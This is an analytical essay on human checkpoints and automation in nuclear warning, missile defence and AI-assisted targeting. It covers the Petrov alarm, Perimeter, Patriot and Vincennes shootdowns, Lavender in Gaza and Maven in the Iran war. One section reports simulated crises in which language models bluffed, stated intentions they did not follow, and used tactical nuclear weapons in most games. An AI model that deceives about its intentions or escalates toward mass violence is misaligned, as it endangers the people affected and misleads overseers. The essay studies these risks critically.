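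Petrov had other reasons to doubt the alert. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles, and he was suspicious that the alert had passed all of the system's 28 or 29 checks so cleanly. Those checks would have added little if they all depended on the same misleading light. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle, which provided a more independent check. Petrov was never certain the alert was false, and 30 years later he put the odds at 50-50.

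Accounts differ on how close the alarm came to causing a launch. In the BBC's account, Petrov decided not to report a strike, and Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if he had. Podvig disputes both points in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). He says the alert went up the chain of command automatically and Petrov could neither approve nor stop a launch. He also says Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order, and would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

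Podvig's argument rests on Soviet procedure. He, Forden and Postol were more cautious in their joint article, where they called the launch authority at the time unclear. Nobody can know what the leadership would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Tensions were high that year, and Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner weeks earlier. But Petrov was one check among several, and the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence.

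### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners also feared the opposite failure, in which a real strike killed the leadership before anyone could order retaliation. They built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, to make sure the order would still go out.

Russia has published no technical description of it. The fullest public accounts are David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand* and an article by Nicholas Thompson in *Wired* the same year, which both drew on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on duty. The system's existence therefore has official confirmation, but the following sequence is only reported:

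1. **Activation.** Perimeter normally lies dormant. Senior leaders switch it on in a crisis.
2. **Sensors.** A network of instruments looks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as tremors, flashes and radiation.
3. **Loss of contact.** The system checks its communication links with the military command. If the links still work, the decision stays with the leadership.
4. **The duty crew.** If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
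5. **Command rockets.** The crew launches rockets that transmit firing orders to the missiles still in their silos.

In these accounts Perimeter is semi-automatic, because people take the last step. It is unclear how much discretion they had. If their orders were to fire once the conditions were met, the launch still depended on them, but they exercised little judgement. They would also have been cut off from their commanders, with hardly any evidence beyond what the machine had already used. Hoffman reports that Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy about a system that gave so few people launch orders "with so much automation".

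### The case for automatic retaliation

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a restraint on Soviet leaders. A leader who receives an uncertain warning, and who may be dead in fifteen minutes, has a strong reason to launch before the missiles arrive. With Perimeter switched on, the leader can wait, because retaliation for a real attack no longer depends on the leader's survival. If the warning is false, no explosions follow and Perimeter does not launch. In the checkpoint model, automating the response to an actual attack makes it less harmful to delay a decision while checking a warning.

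That benefit matters because plans to launch on warning leave little time for checking. Blair argued that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when planners adopted the option of launching while under attack. Earlier safeguards had included confirmation that an attack was in progress or had occurred.

In the 2019 War on the Rocks article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact so much that a president might be unable to respond. They proposed an American system based on AI, with responses decided in advance, that would detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the nuclear forces. It would do more than Perimeter reportedly did, since no crew would have to take the last step.

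Jack Shanahan, the general who then led the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea within weeks. He strongly supported military AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control. One reason to agree with him is that the United States already has another way to assure retaliation. Its missile submarines are very hard to find at sea, so a president can wait without losing the ability to strike back. The submarines still need an order, however, and Lowther and McGiffin's concern that the president and the communication links might not survive is harder to dismiss. More durable links and a clear line of succession would address it without handing the decision to a machine.

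Not all of the false alarms are evidence against automation. In June 1980, a simple program that compared NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data might have stopped SAC crews from starting their engines, which the duty officer did not do. The 1983 alarm is more worrying because the computer applied its checks and still wrongly reported an attack with the highest confidence. Designers can automate a check they have thought of, but the Soviet system had no rule for sunlight on clouds. Perimeter's reported conditions are much harder to meet by accident than those for a satellite warning, since they require signs of explosions and a loss of contact. A conventional war or a large natural disaster could still produce something similar to both.

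Automatic retaliation also raises a moral objection that better sensors cannot resolve. Threatening retaliation may prevent an attack, but once the attack has come, carrying out the threat kills millions of people and saves few or none. A surviving leader could decide against it, a choice that an automatic system removes. Supporters reply that an adversary who expects such hesitation may be more willing to attack. But an automatic system can deter only adversaries who know about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

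### Commitments to a human decision

The nuclear powers' public commitments mostly favour human control, though they cover different parts of the process. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the US Defense Department promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them. The United States, Britain and France issued a similar joint statement that year.

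When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the American and Chinese leaders, but it was narrower than the American policy, which also covers "informing" that decision. A president who personally ordered a launch based on a false AI assessment would comply with the Lima statement. The fault in 1980 was in the information, which only the American policy covers.

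Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 sets a policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, but it does not impose a ban with penalties. It mentions validating communications from commanders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. Congress returned to the subject in a nuclear clause of the 2027 defence bill.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it. None of these commitments gives other countries a way to verify what software a nuclear state uses, and a human approval step is hard to inspect from outside.

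### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early experiment on how language models behave when they play national leaders, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight copies of the same model each controlled a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The team tested five models that are now mainly of historical interest, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

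Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models bluffed, tried to predict each other's moves and tracked whether an opponent's threats were credible.

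Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for use on or near a battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out strategic attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline as time ran out. A test without a deadline could therefore misrepresent how a model would behave in a crisis that lasts minutes.

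The 95% figure is not an estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. Payne wrote the scenarios and the list of available actions, and players may be more likely to consider nuclear escalation in a game built around it. Random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen. The games caused no real deaths, and a model may have treated them as fiction. Because no people played the same games, the results also cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been.

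The games are evidence against assuming that a model will share the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons. They are much weaker evidence about early warning, because the models knew they faced a hostile opponent, while the officers in 1980 and 1983 had to work out whether there was an attack.

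## Missile defence in automatic mode

In February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system had failed to intercept it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it.

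Missile defence is the strongest case for letting a machine act without prior approval. A Patriot crew may have a minute or less to check an alarm, compared with several minutes for the officers who checked NORAD's false alarms, and a missile the crew fails to stop can kill people.

### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer uses each object's flight profile and other characteristics to classify it as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. These characteristics include the object's response to identification friend or foe (IFF), an automatic exchange in which the battery sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies.

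Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot system for more than 35 years, describes its firing modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it, so the operator is a checkpoint. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the crew has only a limited time to veto the launch. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

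Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the computer has many more chances to mistake one object for another. Hawley calls the system's rules "brittle", meaning they handle unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

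That changed in 1991, when crews had to defend against Scuds. Intercepting a ballistic missile happens too fast and is too complex for a person to approve each step. Hawley says the Army came out of the war complacent about automatic mode, then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. He warned against this in a 1992 paper, with no effect.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, leaves even less time. It is a last defence against missiles that have got past a ship's other weapons, and in automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires by itself. Its effective range is about a mile, which a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers in roughly five seconds. The crew's main decision is whether to switch it on. Distant aircraft are out of range if it fires by mistake, but nearby ships can be hit. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett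 fired at a cloud of radar decoys released by the battleship USS Missouri, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They fired and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings. The crew had followed the rules of engagement, and the board found several causes.

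One factor was that the computer's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's transponder also failed to reply to the battery's encrypted identification signal, probably because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A reply would have prevented the attack. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The board found that the missing code made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered either signal.

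The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Better connections to other units would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace and made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Finally, the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms. This crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because the crew appeared to be its target.

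Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both 2003 shootdowns, but the board says the crew decided to launch. If the board is right, human approval failed to prevent the error because the crew had little evidence beyond the computer's classification.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the computers in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

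On 2 April, a Patriot battery near Karbala in central Iraq reported an incoming missile that did not exist. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the command centre accepted the track and that a second battery then also appeared to detect a missile. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. As with the Soviet computer's checks in 1983, the agreement was weak evidence if the reports shared a source of error.

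The officer directing the battle then ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer only wanted them to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

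The official summary quoted by the Post says instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because a single command both ended the hold and allowed the computer to fire. A safer design would have required a separate order to shoot.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Patriots performed well against real missiles in the same war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

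The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up about 18% of the Patriots' engagements. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots wrongly engaged only about one in every 20,000 friendly flights. The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

The board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. It called for more operator control. It also found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

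Tests can miss such problems if they include too few friendly aircraft. In 2005, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, said that evaluating Patriot at battalion level required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

### Changes after the shootdowns

The most drastic change came immediately after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the rule might have done. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

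The Army added oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley found that training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

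The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and an IFF check with a controller after take-off. These measures address a cause of the error before any operator has to decide, so they cause no delay when a missile is approaching.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a computerised system that tracked aircraft and could automate much of the firing sequence, but the captain made the decision to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's sensors had collected accurate data, which showed the airliner climbing, while the crew told the captain it was descending towards the ship.

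The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. An operator picked up a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from a plane still on the ground, and the crew labelled the airliner an F-14. The airliner did not answer their radio warnings. In the last half-minute or so before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown it climbing.

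Medical experts suggested that stress had led the petty officer to reject evidence that contradicted his expectation of an attack. Ding puts more weight on the system's design. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during combat operators had to work this out by comparing altitudes from different moments. An engineer at the manufacturer had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show it.

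Another possible explanation is that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a plane that really was descending, so the crew may have been misled even though the sensors were accurate.

Senior commanders disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude would have settled the question. Crowe had a stake in the matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had at first told the public the plane was diving.

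A fully automatic system might not have spared the airliner. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and crews had local instructions to label all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A machine that fired on every approaching track with that label would also have shot down the airliner. The case is better evidence for automating a check, such as a warning that a supposedly attacking aircraft is climbing, than for automating the decision to fire.

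### What a few seconds of veto are worth

The checkpoint inequality gives a rough idea of how selective a Patriot crew's vetoes must be to do more good than harm. Suppose two in eleven proposed shots are wrong, as in 2003, and vetoing takes no extra time. If letting a missile through does as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the crew must veto wrong shots at more than 4.5 times the rate of right ones. If it does ten times as much harm, the ratio must exceed 45, so a crew that vetoed half of the wrong shots could veto no more than about one in 90 right ones.

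Near a busy airline route, shooting may do more harm than holding fire. If a wrong shot does ten times as much harm as a missed missile, refusing every shot would do less harm than allowing every shot at the same error rate. Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the calculation shows why a desert battery under missile attack and a warship beneath an air corridor need different defaults.

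Whether a crew can reach the required ratio depends on what they can learn in the time available. The captain of the Vincennes had permission to fire once the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he waited until it was about 10 miles away. He spent most of the extra time on the gunboats, and nobody used it to check the altitude. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have learned something by waiting, because the computer was likely to reclassify the track. A working data link might have helped them without a delay.

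Readiness is also a problem. The general in charge of Army air defence described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably under such conditions. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if somebody is at the controls.

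### Limits on place, time and target

If people cannot usefully judge each shot, they can still decide in advance where, when and against what the machine may fire. The US directive on autonomous weapons exempts certain supervised defensive systems from extra review, partly on the basis of such limits.

Limits on target type are attractive for Patriot because it had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003, but they do not help when the computer mistakes interference for a permitted target. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado. The F/A-18, however, was lost even though the batteries were in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles.

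Limits on where a system may fire do not depend on classifying the target correctly. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, and the British inquiry found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered the Patriots' positions. But an enemy may use the corridor too, as Crowe pointed out about the Vincennes, which shot down an airliner inside a recognised air corridor. Such corridors covered more than half of the Gulf, so a ban on firing into them would have left ships badly exposed.

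Operators can also limit automatic mode to the periods when they need it. Hawley supports using it against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm people trying to approve each shot. At other times, the battery can hold fire by default. This protects aircraft, but somebody must recognise the start of an attack and switch modes in time, which is hardest when the attack is a surprise.

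### Drones and missiles since 2024

Recent wars have increased the pressure to automate. In June 2026, the Greek defence news site OnAlert reported in *Drones vs AI* that Ukraine had developed a system that automates 95% of the process of intercepting a drone. That figure measures how much of the work is automated, not how often the system chooses the right target. Automatic interception is easier to justify where no crewed aircraft are flying, since the main danger of a mistake is then to people on the ground.

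Human control has not prevented mistakes in these conditions. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the American aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes constant missile and drone threats from the Houthis in Yemen during the deployment, but says officials considered the incident preventable. Investigators found that the cruiser's watch crew was inadequately trained, as Task & Purpose reported, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the cruiser from firing on the second jet.

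In the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on the morning of 2 March 2026, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The crews survived. CENTCOM did not say in the announcement whether a person or a computer selected the jets as targets.

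In the same week, an Iranian drone strike in Kuwait killed six American soldiers. KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026) reports that the Army's inquiry did not assign blame. A stricter rule to hold fire might have saved the three jets but would not have stopped the drone.

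## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In Israel's war in Gaza and the American war on Iran, decision-support systems helped choose what to bomb. This software recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to a person, and in both wars a person formally approved the strikes. A human checkpoint before an air strike should be especially valuable because later review cannot bring back the dead. But it protects nobody if the approving officer has neither the evidence nor the time to find a mistake.

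### From data to strike

The Israeli and American systems differ, but a target passes through roughly the same stages in both.

| Stage | What happens | How a person can still stop the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Phones, satellites, drones and informants supply records about people and places | Correct or discard a bad record |
| Score | Software or an analyst rates how likely a person or building is to be a military target | Demand a higher score |
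| List | The highest-rated cases go on a list of proposed targets | Investigate a case and remove it |
| Approval | An officer authorises the strike | Refuse |
| Strike | A crew prepares a weapon and fires | Hold fire if the target has left or civilians are present |

The formal checkpoint is an officer's approval of each strike. Intervening earlier affects more cases, because raising the required score can remove thousands of names at once, while refusing approval stops one strike. By the time a case reaches the approving officer, it may be only a name or a set of coordinates with a short summary. The officer cannot tell an old or mistaken entry from a correct one unless somebody checks the underlying records.

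### Lavender's list

The best-known account of machine-made target lists is *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine and its partner site Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham about a program called Lavender, which scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program had learned from data on known members, so it looked for similar habits, such as changing phones often.

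In the first weeks of the war, the officers said, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and their homes as possible targets. The army gave officers general permission to adopt these lists without examining the raw intelligence. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to make sure it was a man. The army had already found that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

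The Conversation describes two other programs that handled the next steps. Habsora proposed buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy? alerted the military when a marked man came home, often to his family. Abraham's sources said that hours could pass between the alert and the strike, and that officers did not always check whether the man was still there, so the last opportunity to stop some strikes also went unused.

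The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the program or its records. The Guardian ran a parallel story, but +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the two reports are not independent.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and its own directives.

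Later evidence supports parts of Abraham's account. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University in which a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, explained how machine learning could use known members of an armed group to find unknown ones. This seems to conflict with the statement that the military uses no such system, although the colonel also stressed that people made the decisions. In December 2024, The Washington Post described Lavender as producing a percentage score for how likely a person was to be a militant.

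The length and quality of the reviews are less certain, because the evidence still comes mainly from Abraham's sources. Their account and the military's could both be partly true, because a program may officially be a database whose output analysts must check, while officers under pressure treat that output as a decision.

### What a 10% error rate means

If 10% of the 37,000 marks were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. This figure doesn't measure deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list, and its strikes on homes also killed people who were not on it.

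Gaza had about 2.2 million residents, so 3,700 wrong marks would be fewer than two per thousand residents. The one-in-ten figure therefore does not mean that Lavender misjudged a tenth of the people it examined. The base rate explains why the two rates differ, as it did for the weapon detector in the first section.

The 10% error rate came from a sample of several hundred cases that officers checked by hand, according to Abraham's sources. The officers counted people with only a loose connection to an armed group as errors, along with people who had none. The rate would also change if commanders lowered the required score to get more targets, because the extra names would be weaker cases and probably wrong more often.

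Checking that a target is male catches only the errors that involve women. If one in ten of the wrongly marked people were women, the check would stop 370 of the 3,700 errors and pass the other 3,330. At 20 seconds each, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

A hundred officers working ten hours a day could spend an hour on each of the 37,000 cases and finish in 37 days, starting with the people the army most wanted to strike. Some militants would fight in the meantime, but an officer who wrongly removes a low-ranking militant from the list can restore the name the next day. A Patriot crew has less time, since a wrongful veto may let a missile through within a minute. The checkpoint model favours a thorough review of the list because a wrongful veto there is mostly reversible and a wrongful approval is not.

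The argument for a faster process is that human analysts could not find targets quickly enough. +972 Magazine traces it to a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, who wrote of a "human bottleneck" both in locating new targets and in approving them. Software that finds more candidates speeds up the locating but adds to the work of approving. If the army then shortens the review to keep up, it removes most of the human check on targets.

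### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States used different software against Iran, the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack it and with which munitions.

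The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day averaged about one target every 86 seconds.

That figure does not measure how long anyone spent on a given target, because teams can work in parallel and much of the work may have been done earlier. If 100 analysts had divided 1,000 targets among them, each could have spent an hour on each of their ten targets in a ten-hour shift. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) referred to preselected lists of targets for the initial strikes.

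Accounts of the AI's role in choosing targets also conflict. Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, and Anthropic was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. A model that ranks or summarises targets already in a database has much less influence over the list than one that proposes new targets. The public evidence does not show which account is correct.

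### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Decoder reports an estimated 120 children killed, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. The building had once been part of the base, but a wall separated the two by 2016, according to an Amnesty International study of satellite images cited by Air Force Times.

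The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary American military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had taken the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). People familiar with the targeting also told The Washington Post (2026) that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

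Outdated data is the best-supported part of the explanation. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Kaine complains in his letter that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

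No public evidence shows that a software error caused the Iran school strike, meaning that Maven or Claude turned correct data into a wrong recommendation. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

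Palantir has an obvious interest in its denial, and Amodei's statement does not settle the question. The missing connection between the analyst's tool and the database was also a technical fault, though one unrelated to AI. Air Force Times cites 2024 figures that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are a reason to check Maven's output, but they do not explain Minab, where the building's official entry was already wrong.

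CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources attributed the decision to "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and said it contributed directly to the Minab school strike (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the warnings were part of the platform staff use to develop targets and called for them to verify old intelligence again.

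Semafor's account is less critical of the reviewers, noting that people working from the old information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared recent satellite photographs with earlier ones. A warning about the age of the data would have given them a reason to make that comparison, which would have revealed new walls and a separate entrance. The warning alone would not have shown that the building was a school, but the school also had its own website.

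American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone requested vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the project that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues on legal grounds that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

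Some press reports citing US officials also blame over-reliance on AI. This could mean that reviewers trusted a machine's recommendation about this building, which would be automation bias, or that commanders relied on AI to sustain a pace that left no time to check old entries. The reports of bypassed warnings fit the second explanation better, and no public account describes an officer deferring to a machine's judgement about the school.

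An army without AI could have made the same mistake, since human reviewers had left the entry in place for years. But it might have struck fewer targets that day and checked each more carefully. A fresh check would probably have caused little delay, because the building could not move and commanders could have left its coordinates out of the opening attack while the rest went ahead.

Automation could also have helped here. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. But such a check has to be able to stop a strike, because the existing platform already raised alerts about old data and commanders were free to ignore them.

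### The Pentagon inquiry

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Within a week it had finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

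A US official gave CNN a different explanation. The Pentagon had appointed a general from outside Central Command to run an independent investigation, which was meant to replace the third stage. The general submitted findings in April, but the official said they needed further work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The 2019 note makes that plausible. But one of CNN's sources said both reviews could have run at the same time.

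In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said that by October the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November, and that the document had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

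The delay affects more than accountability, because the strikes on Iran continued and the findings could help prevent another error. Cohen's sources said Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with people involved in the strike, although commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used the information in them. If other entries in the database are equally old, every week that commanders go without that information exposes more people to the same mistake.

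### Whether volume empties the review

The military argues that these systems let people consider more intelligence and make lawful decisions sooner. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A planner who sees everything in one place should be less likely to miss a record. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI tools helped to pick targets and insisted that humans approved the strikes.

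Speed can also save lives. A mobile missile launcher may leave before a slow review ends, and the missile it fires may kill people, so delay is dangerous, as it is in missile defence. But a headquarters or a warehouse will usually be in the same place tomorrow, so commanders can set a longer review for fixed sites without slowing the hunt for launchers. Fixed sites may also be urgent targets on the first day of a war, because an enemy may empty its bases after the first explosion, but staff can vet these sites months in advance.

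Critics reply that human approval becomes a formality as the number of targets grows. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that such approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the systems mainly serve to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. If so, delaying strikes for a fuller review may do less military harm than commanders assume.

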